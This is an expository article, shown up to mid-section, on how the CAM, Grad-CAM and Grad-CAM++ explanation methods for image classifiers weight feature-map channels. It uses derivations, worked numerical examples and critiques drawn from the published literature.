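# How Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and XGrad-CAM Weight Feature-Map Channels

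## What does it mean to weight the channels of a network?

Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and XGrad-CAM are methods for explaining the decisions of image classifiers. Given an image and a class, say "dog", each method produces a heatmap the size of the image, bright where the evidence for "dog" lies and dark elsewhere. All three were designed for convolutional neural networks. They take the grids of numbers that one layer of the network computes for the image, multiply each grid by a weight, and add up the results. They differ only in how they choose the weights. The "CAM" in the names stands for class activation mapping, an older method that takes the weights from the network itself.

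### Feature maps

A convolutional layer slides a small filter across its input. At each position it multiplies the numbers under the filter by the filter's own numbers, which training has set, and adds up the products. For an input $X$, an $m \times n$ filter $W$ and a constant $b$ (the bias), Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, write the output at position $(i,j)$ as

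$$Y_{ij} = \sum_{u=0}^{m-1}\sum_{v=0}^{n-1} X_{i+u,\,j+v}\,W_{uv} + b.$$

If the input has several channels, such as the red, green and blue of a photograph, the filter has a slice for each channel, and the sum covers all of them. The network then applies a nonlinear function, usually the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

The resulting grid is called a feature map, or channel, and its entries are activations. A layer has many filters, so it produces many feature maps. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a 2014 network used throughout this literature, produces 512 feature maps, each a 14 × 14 grid. In what follows, $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$, and $Z$ is the number of positions in a channel, which is 196 for this layer.

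A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position, so shifting a pattern in the input shifts the response by the same amount. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, call this property translation equivariance. Because of it, a feature map carries information about location. Pooling layers between the convolutional layers make that information coarser. They replace each small block of activations with its maximum or average, typically halving the grid's height and width. In VGG-16, four halvings reduce a 224 × 224 image to a 14 × 14 grid, so neighbouring cells in the last convolutional layer are 16 input pixels apart.

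Activations in deeper layers also depend on a larger part of the image. Two stacked 3 × 3 filters cover a 5 × 5 area, and pooling enlarges this area further. An early channel can therefore respond to little more than an edge, while a late one can respond to a dog's face. A late channel can still retain some information about position, because the area that actually drives it is much smaller than the filter and pooling sizes allow. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) reports measurements of this difference, which is greatest in the later layers.

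*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) tests how far deep channels correspond to objects and their parts, using a VGG-16 trained to classify scenes. It compares each channel's active region with segmented regions for 1,825 concepts. Channels in the last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The number of matched parts peaked at 25 two layers earlier, so the last layer leans towards whole objects.

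The threshold for a match was low, though, at an overlap of 4% (the shared area divided by the combined area). *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises earlier work that used the same measure for this low threshold. Even in ResNet, supposedly the most interpretable network in that work, only a small fraction of channels exceeded 4% with any concept. According to *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016), some object parts have no matching filter or combination of filters, and the parts that do emerge tend to be those that help distinguish the object from others. The idea that each channel detects one part is therefore useful but only approximate. The algebra below works whatever the channels respond to.

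### Class scores and gradients

The layers after the last convolutional layer turn the feature maps into one number per class. This number is the class score, $S^c$ for class $c$. A final step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P^c = \frac{\exp(S^c)}{\sum_d \exp(S^d)}.$$

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the class score before the softmax. The softmax probability of "dog" can rise just because the score for "cat" has fallen, whereas $S^{\text{dog}}$ is the score for "dog" alone.

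The gradient measures how the class score reacts to a small change in an activation:

$$g^k_{ij} = \frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

If $g^k_{ij}$ is 0.5, raising that activation by 0.01 raises the class score by about 0.005. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes this derivative for every position of every channel in one backward pass through the network. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has about 100,000 such derivatives. The derivatives for one channel form a grid of the same shape as its feature map, called the channel's gradient map.

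A gradient measures how the class score responds to a small change in an activation. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* that this is sensitivity, not necessarily causal contribution. For example, an activation of zero can have a large gradient because the score would rise if the activation grew, even though it currently adds nothing to the score.

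### The shared formula

With these pieces in hand, the recipe common to the three methods is a single line:

$$\text{heatmap}(i,j) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

Here $w_k$ is the channel weight, a single number for all of channel $k$. Eshghi and colleagues give the same general form for the CAM family, whose members differ mostly in how they estimate the weights, which layer they use, and how they test the result. The target layer, which supplies the feature maps, is usually the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues expect this layer to offer the best compromise between high-level content and spatial detail. In their experiments, the heatmaps got steadily worse at shallower layers.

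In this formula, a channel weight scales a whole feature map by the same factor, so it cannot strengthen the left half of the map relative to the right. Where every channel is zero, the heatmap is zero whatever the weights are. For VGG-16, there are 512 weights to choose, and the image and the network determine everything else.

Weights can be negative, so the sum can be too. The outer ReLU sets negative positions to zero. *Grad-CAM* argues that the heatmap should show what supports the chosen class, and that negative positions probably belong to other classes in the image. The paper also tests this step on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by drawing a box around the bright region of the heatmap and comparing it with the true box around the object. Removing the ReLU raises the error rate from 59.65% to 74.98%, by far the largest effect of any change to the heatmap formula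 itself in those experiments.

For display, interpolation enlarges the coarse grid to the size of the image, and rescaling maps its values onto the range from 0 to 1, commonly by subtracting the smallest value and then dividing by the largest remaining value. Enlarging the grid adds no detail. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of medical uses, lists CAM's low resolution as a pitfall because the maps may miss small structures in tissue.

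Because the heatmap is rescaled at the end, **multiplying every channel weight by the same positive number $\lambda$ doesn't change the finished heatmap**. The sum is multiplied by $\lambda$, the ReLU and the interpolation preserve that factor, and the final division cancels it. Only the ratios between the weights matter, so two formulas for $w_k$ can produce the same heatmap even if one divides by $Z$ and the other doesn't.

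Brightness can't be compared between heatmaps, because a class with a score of 12 and a class with a score of 0.3 both get a map whose brightest point is 1.

### Where the original CAM gets its weights

Most classifiers of the early 2010s passed their last feature maps through several fully connected layers to compute the class scores. *Network In Network* (2013) replaced these layers with global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its average over all positions, in order to curb overfitting. Each class had its own feature map, and the averages went directly into the softmax.

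Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, saw that average pooling also makes a classifier easy to explain. They put one linear layer between the averages and the softmax, so that any number of channels could feed any number of classes. Call a network of this kind a GAP network. Its class score is

$$S^c = \sum_k w^c_k \cdot \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij},$$

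where $w^c_k$ is the linear layer's weight from channel $k$ to class $c$. (Zhou and colleagues write the pooling as a plain sum, without the $1/Z$, and set the bias to zero because it hardly affects accuracy.)

Both sums are finite, so their order makes no difference. Swap them:

$$S^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The expression in brackets has one value for each position, and CAM uses the resulting map as its explanation. The average of the map over all positions equals the class score exactly, so each cell holds that position's share of the score. The original method uses no gradients. It also applies no ReLU, so negative cells stay in the map as evidence against the class.

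The weight $w^c_k$ can also be read as the importance of channel $k$ for class $c$. Zhou and colleagues ranked the channels by this weight and looked at what activated the top ones. For the Lakeland terrier, the top channels responded to dog faces and body fur. For the scene class "living room", they responded to sofas, tables and fireplaces.

The swap needs a GAP network because every step after the feature maps must be linear and treat all positions alike. VGG-16 meets neither condition, because its first fully connected layer has a separate weight for each position of each channel, and ReLUs separate its fully connected layers. It therefore has no single weight for how much channel 37 contributes to the "dog" score.

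Zhou and colleagues rebuilt the networks they wanted to explain. They replaced the fully connected layers with a convolutional layer of 1,024 filters, followed by average pooling and a linear layer, and continued training on 1.3 million images. In GoogLeNet they also removed some convolutional layers, which raised the resolution of the last feature maps from 7 × 7 to 14 × 14. This version classified images slightly less accurately than the original but located objects better, with a top-5 localization error of 43.0% compared with 49.3%.

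They report that classification performance usually drops by 1–2%. That fits the top-5 error, where a prediction counts as right if the true class is among the five best guesses. Top-1 error rose more, from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGGnet and from 31.9% to 35.0% for GoogLeNet. For AlexNet, an older network, it rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, but adding two convolutional layers brought it down to 44.9%.

Arguably, a bigger objection than the loss of accuracy is that someone who wants to know why an existing VGG-16 made a decision gets an explanation of a different network, with new layers and new training. Many later designs, including ResNet, already end in average pooling and one linear layer, so CAM works on them without changes to the architecture.

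### A worked example

Take a GAP network with two channels, each a 2 × 2 grid. Suppose channel 1 responds to faces and channel 2 to fur, and that an image of a dog produces

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both feature maps add up to 4, so both have an average of 1. After pooling, nothing distinguishes them except the weights. Let the linear layer's weights for the class be $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 1$. The class score is $2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 1 = 3$, and the map is

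$$2A^1 + A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 3 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The map's entries add up to 12, and their average is 3, the same as the class score. The largest entry is at the top left, on the face.

Raising $w_2$ from 1 to 4, with the image, the feature maps and $w_1$ unchanged, increases the bottom-right cell from 2 to 8. The top-left cell stays at 6, so the peak moves to the opposite corner, onto the fur. The table shows this case and two others, with a slash separating the rows of each grid. The last column shows the result after the ReLU and the rescaling in the shared formula.

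| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Weighted sum | Class score | After ReLU and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 6, 3 / 1, 2 | 3 | 1, 0.4 / 0, 0.2 |
| (2, 4) | 6, 6 / 4, 8 | 6 | 0.5, 0.5 / 0, 1 |
| (4, 2) | 12, 6 / 2, 4 | 6 | 1, 0.4 / 0, 0.2 |
| (2, −1) | 6, 1 / −1, −2 | 1 | 1, 0.17 / 0, 0 |

Doubling both weights, from (2, 1) to (4, 2), doubles the class score but doesn't change the finished heatmap. The weights (2, 4) and (4, 2) give the same class score but put the heatmap's peak in different corners. With these two feature maps, the peak changes corners when $w_2$ passes 1.5 times $w_1$. In the last row, the ReLU sets the two negative cells to zero, so the heatmap's average is 1.75 while the class score is 1. In CAM, the average equals the class score only before the ReLU is applied.

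In a GAP network, the linear layer contains the channel weights, and swapping the order of the sums justifies using them. Without that layer, gradients are an obvious substitute, since backpropagation computes them for any differentiable network. But each channel has a grid of $Z$ gradients, and the formula needs a single weight. Grad-CAM takes the plain average of the grid, which on a GAP network gives CAM's own weights up to a common factor. Grad-CAM++ takes a weighted sum of only the positive gradients, and XGrad-CAM averages the gradients with more weight where the activation is stronger. Each rule produces a weight, but that leaves open what $w_k$ should be when no linear layer supplies it.

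## Why does Grad-CAM average the gradients?

Grad-CAM's weight for a channel is the plain average of that channel's gradient map:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij}.$$

Selvaraju and colleagues compute the heatmap for a class such as "dog" in four steps, without rebuilding or retraining the network:

1. Run the image through the network once, keeping the feature maps of the target layer.
2. Backpropagate from the class scores, starting with a 1 for "dog" and a 0 for every other class, and stop at the target layer. This gives one gradient map per channel.
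3. Average each gradient map to get $w_k$.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add up the results, and apply the ReLU.

Grad-CAM needs only a partial backward pass, which in VGG-16 goes through three fully connected layers and a pooling layer but skips the convolutional layers, where most of the network's computation happens. The obvious alternative is occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time, reruns the network, and records how far the score falls. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's heatmaps look much like occlusion maps and take orders of magnitude less computation.

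The score can be for a class or any other differentiable output, such as the probability of a caption or of an answer to a question about the image. Reversing the sign of every gradient reverses the sign of every weight, and the ReLU then keeps the regions that lower the class score.

### The link to CAM

The main argument for averaging the gradients is that it reproduces CAM wherever CAM applies, as Selvaraju and colleagues prove in an appendix. If $F^k$ is the average of feature map $k$, a GAP network's class score is $S^c = \sum_k w^c_k F^k$.

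An activation in channel $k$ can affect the score only through $F^k$, so the chain rule gives

$$g^k_{ij} = \frac{\partial S^c}{\partial F^k}\cdot\frac{\partial F^k}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

The first factor is $w^c_k$, because the score is linear in $F^k$. The second is $1/Z$, because each activation makes up one $Z$-th of the average. Hence

$$g^k_{ij} = \frac{w^c_k}{Z} \quad\text{at every position.}$$

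The gradient map is constant. Adding up its $Z$ entries gives $w^c_k$, the CAM weight, and Grad-CAM's average is that sum divided by $Z$:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij} = \frac{w^c_k}{Z}.$$

In the two-channel example above, the linear layer's weights were 2 and 1 and each grid had four positions, so the gradient is 0.5 at every position in the first channel and 0.25 at every position in the second. Grad-CAM's weights are therefore 0.5 and 0.25, which have the same ratio as 2 and 1. After ReLU and rescaling, Grad-CAM and CAM give the same heatmap.

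The paper's appendix shows that Grad-CAM's weight is proportional to CAM's, with a factor of $1/Z$. The main text slightly overstates this by calling the two equal. Selvaraju and colleagues likewise write in a 2016 workshop abstract that the two "are precisely" the same. In the 2019 journal version, they moved the proof into the main text and mentioned the constant there.

Zhou and colleagues pool with a plain sum, so every entry of the gradient map is $w^c_k$ and the average equals the CAM weight exactly. The factor never changes the finished heatmap, but it would affect comparisons of raw weights between a 14 × 14 layer and a 7 × 7 one.

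The journal version also lists results for GoogLeNet, which already ends in average pooling and a linear layer. Grad-CAM and CAM have identical localization errors on this network, 60.09% for the top guess and 49.34% for the top five, as follows from the proof.

### "Partial linearization"

Only GAP networks have CAM weights to recover, so the average needs another interpretation in other networks. Selvaraju and colleagues describe $w_k$ as "a partial linearization of the deep network downstream from A", where A is the set of feature maps. They explain in the journal version that backpropagation amounts to a series of matrix products of the layers' weight matrices and the derivatives of their activation functions.

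The derivative of a ReLU is 1 if its input is positive and 0 if its input is negative. For one particular image, then, each ReLU in VGG-16 either passes its input on unchanged or blocks it. Once it is settled which ReLUs pass and which block, the fully connected layers collapse into a single linear function, and the gradients are its coefficients. If $\Delta^k_{ij}$ is a small change to an activation,

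$$S^c(A+\Delta) \approx S^c(A) + \sum_k\sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij}\,\Delta^k_{ij}.$$

In a ReLU network, this linearization is exact as long as the change is too small to turn any ReLU on or off, or to alter which activation a max-pooling layer selects. It is presumably "partial" because it covers only the layers after the target layer.

That accounts for the gradients but not for averaging them. The average corresponds to one specific change, in which every activation of channel $k$ rises by the same small amount $\delta$. The score then changes by

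$$\delta\sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij} = \delta Z w_k,$$

so $w_k$ measures how the score responds to a uniform lift of the whole channel.

Raising every activation by the same amount may not be the right change to consider. Suppose a channel responds to dog faces and is active at 3 of its 196 positions. A uniform increase mostly adds a weak dog-face signal where the image shows sky or grass, and 193 of the 196 gradients in the average measure the effect of that addition. One could instead raise each activation by the same percentage, which strengthens the existing pattern. The response to that change weights each gradient by its activation, which is why XGrad-CAM gives the channel a different weight.

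### Many rules agree with CAM

The proof shows that Grad-CAM generalizes CAM. It doesn't show that Grad-CAM is the only rule that does, or the best one. Take any set of numbers $p_{ij}$ that add up to 1, and use them to form a weighted average of the gradient map. On a GAP network,

$$\sum_{i,j} p_{ij}\,g^k_{ij} = \frac{w^c_k}{Z}\sum_{i,j}p_{ij} = \frac{w^c_k}{Z}.$$

When a channel's gradients are the same at every position, as they are in the networks CAM applies to, any weighted average of them gives the same value. Using only the top-left gradient of the 196 as the channel weight would therefore also be a strict generalization of CAM, as would using the median or the maximum. On VGG-16, where gradients vary by position, these rules can give different weights, and agreement with CAM is not a reason to choose one over another.

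Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020) introduced XGrad-CAM in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, where they complain that nobody had explained why Grad-CAM uses the average. They also prove that Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and Ablation-CAM all give channel $k$ the weight $w^c_k/Z$ on a GAP network. Ablation-CAM doesn't use gradients. In the form that Fu and colleagues use, it sets a channel to zero and divides the resulting drop in the class score by the sum of the channel's activations. On a GAP network the drop is $w^c_k F^k$ and the sum is $Z F^k$, so the quotient is $w^c_k/Z$.

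A method can generalize CAM without giving each channel a single weight. Draelos and Carin (2020) prove in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that HiResCAM, which multiplies the gradient and activation at each position, also generalizes CAM.

The requirement to match the ratios between CAM's weights excludes some rules, such as summing the gradients only at positions where the channel is active. On a GAP network, this sum would be $w^c_k/Z$ times the number of active positions. That number differs between channels, so the ratios between the weights would no longer match CAM's.

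Draelos and Carin think that CAM's pooling step was the likely motivation for averaging the gradients. If so, the analogy is loose. In a GAP network, one number per channel is enough to describe what happens next because the network averages its activations. Grad-CAM averages gradients instead, and the networks it is used on may not average their activations.

Selvaraju and colleagues give one empirical reason for averaging the gradients. Averaging localized objects slightly better than taking the maximum, with an error of 59.65% against 59.96%. They suggest that the maximum is less robust to noise. A gap of 0.31 percentage points is weak evidence, and the maximum is only one possible alternative to averaging.

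### What the average discards

Consider a network that ends in one linear layer with a separate weight for every position of every channel, and no bias. The gradients are then simply those weights. Keep the two feature maps from the earlier example, with channel 1 responding to faces and channel 2 to fur:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

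Let the gradient maps be

$$g^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad g^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A face in the top-left corner strongly raises the class score, and a face anywhere else lowers it. The class score is $4\cdot3 - 2\cdot1 + 0.25\cdot4 = 11$, and the face channel contributes 10 of the 11. But the entries of $g^1$ add up to zero, so Grad-CAM gives the face channel a weight of zero and builds the heatmap from the fur channel alone.

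| Position | Contribution to the class score | Grad-CAM after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 12 | 0 |
| Top right | −1.75 | 0.5 |
| Bottom left | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Bottom right | 0.5 | 1 |

The cell that contributes most to the score is the darkest in the heatmap. The top-right cell, which lowers the score, is half as bright as the maximum. If the linear layer gave faces no weight, with four zeros in $g^1$, the heatmap would be exactly the same.

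Complete cancellation is an extreme case, but averaging loses some information whenever the gradients vary by position. Draelos and Carin point out that each channel enters the Grad-CAM sum with its relative magnitudes intact and its signs either all unchanged or all inverted. If the gradients would strengthen a channel's response on the left and reverse it on the right, averaging them removes that difference.

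Averaging the gradients can also cause the opposite error, highlighting places that have no effect on the score. To test this, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network similar to VGG-16, with final feature maps of 14 × 14. They permanently set to zero all the weights from the bottom nine rows of these maps to the first fully connected layer. As a result, the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, cannot influence any class score. The network still learned to classify ImageNet photographs, with a top-5 accuracy of 87.0%.

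In this network, 126 of the 196 gradients in each channel are exactly zero. The other 70 determine the average, which Grad-CAM then applies to all 14 rows. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on images with one object in the visible part and another in the invisible strip. They divided the norm of the heatmap within the strip (the square root of the sum of its squared values) by the norm of the whole heatmap. This ratio averaged 22.7% on one set of images and 21.6% on another, whereas a faithful heatmap would score zero. These figures show that the error is possible, but an ordinary VGG-16 has no invisible strip, so they don't measure how large the error usually is.

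Blurring can make a heatmap cover the object better, even though the map then describes the network less accurately. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers a Grad-CAM heatmap and a HiResCAM heatmap for each of 250 combinations of image and class. For most classes, the workers judged Grad-CAM's highlight to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with the true outlines of objects, at 31.8% against 29.1% on one network and 29.4% against 28.9% on another. Yet on these networks, which end in one linear layer, HiResCAM's map provably shows the locations that the network used.

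### The first results

In their main test, Selvaraju and colleagues measured how well heatmaps locate objects, using an unmodified VGG-16 and the validation images of the 2015 ImageNet challenge (ILSVRC-15). For each predicted class, they kept the part of the heatmap above 15% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region.

| Method | Top-1 localization error | Top-5 localization error | Top-1 classification error |
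|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on VGG-16 | 56.51% | 46.41% | 30.38% |
| CAM on modified VGG-16 | 57.20% | 45.14% | 33.40% |

(The 59.65% quoted earlier for Grad-CAM comes from a single crop of each image, and the 56.51% from ten.)

Grad-CAM did better than CAM for the top guess but worse for the top five. Even the top-1 lead is weak evidence about the weights, because the challenge counts an answer as correct only if both the class and the box are right, and Grad-CAM's unmodified VGG-16 classifies better than CAM's network. If the two top-1 columns describe the same predictions, Grad-CAM's box was right for 62.5% of the images that its network classified correctly, compared with 64.3% for CAM, so Grad-CAM's 0.69-point lead could come entirely from classification.

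Grad-CAM clearly beat two other methods that ran on the same unmodified network, so differences in classification can't explain the gap. Boxes derived from pixel-level gradients had a top-1 localization error of 61.12%, and boxes from c-MWP, a method that traces the winning class back through the network, had an error of 70.92%.

The second test compared each heatmap with an occlusion map, which shows how much the network's score changes when each patch of the image is covered. The occlusion map served as the reference for which patches matter to the network. Selvaraju and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the two maps on 2,510 images from PASCAL VOC 2007, where 1 means they rank the patches in the same order and 0 means no relation. Grad-CAM reached 0.254, c-MWP 0.220 and CAM 0.208.

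Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the network than earlier methods. It had the highest correlation of the three, but 0.254 is still weak. CAM again needs a modified network. Neither test compared averaging with another way of reducing the same gradient maps to one number per channel.

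## How does Grad-CAM++ derive its weights, and is the derivation sound?

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) replaced Grad-CAM's plain average of the gradients with a weighted sum of the positive gradients, partly to handle images with several instances of the same object.

Suppose a photograph shows three dogs in different poses. Each dog may activate a different channel, one over a large area and another at only a few positions. Because Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients over all $Z$ positions, a channel with non-zero gradients at only a few of them tends to get a small weight, and the dog it responds to then fades from the heatmap. The same can happen to the parts of a single object if different channels respond to them.

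### The footprint example

Chattopadhyay and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented case, in which a network decides only whether an object is present. Three channels have 80 positions each. An activation is 1 where the channel detects its pattern and 0 everywhere else. The channels' footprints, meaning the number of positions at which each is active, are 15, 4 and 2. The gradient is also 1 where the channel is active and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM's weights are therefore

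$$w_1 = \frac{15}{80}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{4}{80}, \qquad w_3 = \frac{2}{80}.$$

If the three active areas don't overlap, each appears in the heatmap with a brightness equal to its channel's weight. After rescaling, the large area has a brightness of 1, the middle one 0.27 and the small one 0.13.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues want all three areas to be equally bright, which requires a weight of 1 for each channel. To get these weights, they multiply each gradient by a coefficient before adding the gradients up. In the example, the coefficient at an active position is 1 divided by the sum of the channel's gradients, so it is 1/15 in the first channel, 1/4 in the second and 1/2 in the third.

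Under the example's assumptions, equal brightness is reasonable to want. If the class score is the sum of gradient times activation, each of the 21 active positions contributes exactly 1 to it, but Grad-CAM's heatmap doesn't show that these contributions are equal.

But several simpler rules also solve the example. HiResCAM multiplies gradient and activation position by position, which gives a value of 1 at all 21 positions. XGrad-CAM averages each channel's gradients, counting positions with stronger activations more, and gives each channel a weight of 1. Dividing the sum of the gradients by the number of positions where the channel is active, instead of by $Z$, also gives each channel a weight of 1.

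The coefficients from the example also don't work as a general rule. Suppose the gradients in the third channel were 0.01 instead of 1, so that the channel hardly affected the class score. Dividing them by their sum would still give the channel a weight of 1. Every channel with at least one positive gradient would get this same weight, whether the class was "dog" or "cat". Grad-CAM++ therefore needs coefficients that reduce the effect of footprint but keep the differences in how strongly channels affect the score.

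### Do gradients vanish where a channel is inactive?

The example holds only if the gradient is zero wherever the activation is zero. This isn't always true, because an inactive position can still have a large gradient.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive the gradients explicitly for a small network with one convolutional layer, a max-pooling layer and several fully connected layers. The gradient at a pooled position is the sum, over every route from that position to the class score that passes only through ReLUs that are on, of the product of the weights along the route. The activation at the position doesn't appear in this sum and affects it only by helping to determine which ReLUs are on.

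Their larger network, which blocks the bottom nine rows of its final feature maps, violates the assumption in the opposite way. A channel can be active in those rows, but its gradients there are all zero.

Max pooling makes the assumption partly true in an ordinary VGG-16. The pooling layer after the last convolutional layer keeps only the largest activation in each 2 × 2 block, so at most 49 of a channel's 196 gradients can differ from zero. An inactive position has a gradient of zero if its block contains an active one. However, an active position also has a gradient of zero if another position in its block is more active, and a block with no activity can still pass a gradient back to one of its positions.

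The assumption is false in a GAP network, where every position of a channel has the same gradient, whether or not the channel is active there. Grad-CAM therefore gives channels with footprints of 15, 4 and 2 equal weights if the linear layer does, and the footprint problem doesn't arise. This weakens the Grad-CAM++ derivation, which starts from the score equation of a GAP network.

Footprints therefore distort Grad-CAM's weights more in some networks than in others. An invented example can show that the distortion is possible, but not that it is common.

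### Two differentiations

Let $Y$ be the score to be explained, which in Grad-CAM++ can be any smooth function of the network's class score. Grad-CAM++ defines the channel weight as

$$w_k = \sum_{i,j} \alpha^k_{ij}\,\text{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right),$$

where $\alpha^k_{ij}$ is the pixel coefficient, the factor by which the method multiplies the positive gradient at each position. The ReLU discards negative gradients. Chattopadhyay and colleagues prefer positive gradients because these mark features that raise the score.

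To find the pixel coefficients, they borrow CAM's equation for the class score. Write $T_k = \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$ for the total activation of channel $k$. On a GAP network that pools with a plain sum, the score is

$$Y = \sum_k w_k\,T_k.$$

They substitute their own definition of $w_k$ into this equation. They also drop the ReLU, on the grounds that it only acts as a threshold for the gradients, and put it back at the end:

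$$Y = \sum_k \left(\sum_{a,b} \alpha^k_{ab}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k_{ab}}\right) T_k.$$

(The letters $a$ and $b$ run over the same positions as $i$ and $j$. They keep the two sums apart.) The aim is to isolate a single coefficient $\alpha^k_{ij}$, which sits inside a double sum. Chattopadhyay and colleagues do this by differentiating both sides with respect to the activation at its position, $A^k_{ij}$. Each term on the right is a product, and they obtain

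$$\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \sum_{a,b} \alpha^k_{ab}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k_{ab}} + T_k\,\alpha^k_{ij}\,\frac{\partial^2 Y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}.$$

The first term on the right comes from differentiating $T_k$, which rises by 1 when the activation rises by 1. The second comes from differentiating the gradient inside the brackets.

One sum over all positions remains, so they differentiate with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ again:

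$$\frac{\partial^2 Y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2} = 2\,\alpha^k_{ij}\,\frac{\partial^2 Y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2} + T_k\,\alpha^k_{ij}\,\frac{\partial^3 Y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^3}.$$

Now $\alpha^k_{ij}$ is the only coefficient left. Solving for it gives

$$\alpha^k_{ij} = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 Y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}}{2\,\dfrac{\partial^2 Y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2} + T_k\,\dfrac{\partial^3 Y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^3}}.$$

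### From third derivatives to first

Backpropagation computes first derivatives quickly, but second and third derivatives at 100,000 positions would take a lot of computation. A worse problem is that in a ReLU network, the class score $S^c$ varies linearly with small changes in the activations, so its second and third derivatives are zero. If $Y$ were the class score, as it is in Grad-CAM, every pixel coefficient would be 0/0.

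Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead set $Y = \exp(S^c)$, which they justify by saying that $Y$ only has to be smooth and that the exponential function can be differentiated any number of times. With $g = g^k_{ij}$ for the gradient of the class score, the derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = e^{S^c} g, \qquad \frac{\partial^2 Y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2} = e^{S^c} g^2, \qquad \frac{\partial^3 Y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^3} = e^{S^c} g^3.$$

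The second derivative should also contain the second derivative of $S^c$, but that is zero in a ReLU network. The factor $e^{S^c}$ appears in every term and cancels:

$$\alpha^k_{ij} = \frac{g^2}{2g^2 + g^3\,T_k}.$$

Implementations of Grad-CAM++ use this closed form. It contains only first derivatives, so one backward pass is enough, as in Grad-CAM. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) points out that the squares and cubes of the gradient can replace the higher derivatives only if the class score passes through an exponential. The ReLU network has no curvature of its own, so all the curvature in the formula comes from the exponential.

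Where the gradient isn't zero, dividing the top and bottom by $g^2$ makes the formula easier to read:

$$\alpha^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{2 + g^k_{ij}\,T_k}.$$

The coefficient is close to 1/2 when the gradient times the channel's total activation is small, and it shrinks as that product grows. Where the gradient is zero, implementations set the coefficient to zero, but any value would give the same result because the coefficient is multiplied by the gradient.

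Strictly, the weight also contains the factor $e^{S^c}$, because the gradient of $Y$ is $e^{S^c}g$. This factor is the same for every channel, so rescaling the heatmap removes it. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM with Positive Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2022) recommends leaving it out because exponentials of large scores can cause numerical problems.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also work out the derivatives for the case where $Y$ is the softmax probability $P^c$. This version needs the gradients of every class. If $g^{(d)}$ is the gradient of class $d$'s score at the position in question and $\bar g = \sum_d P^d g^{(d)}$ is the average over classes, weighted by probability, then

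$$\frac{\partial P^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = P^c\left(g^{(c)} - \bar g\right), \qquad \frac{\partial^2 P^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2} = P^c\left[\left(g^{(c)} - \bar g\right)^2 - V\right],$$

where $V = \sum_d P^d \left(g^{(d)} - \bar g\right)^2$ is the variance of the gradients across classes. The third derivative also involves all the classes. The formula still needs no derivative of a class score beyond the first, but it generally takes one backward pass per class, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

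### The closed form in the footprint example

The closed form doesn't give equal weights in the example that motivated it. In a channel with footprint $n$, the total activation is $n$ and the gradient at each active position is 1, so each pixel coefficient is $1/(2+n)$. Adding up the $n$ positions gives a weight of $n/(n+2)$:

$$w_1 = \frac{15}{17}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{4}{6}, \qquad w_3 = \frac{2}{4}.$$

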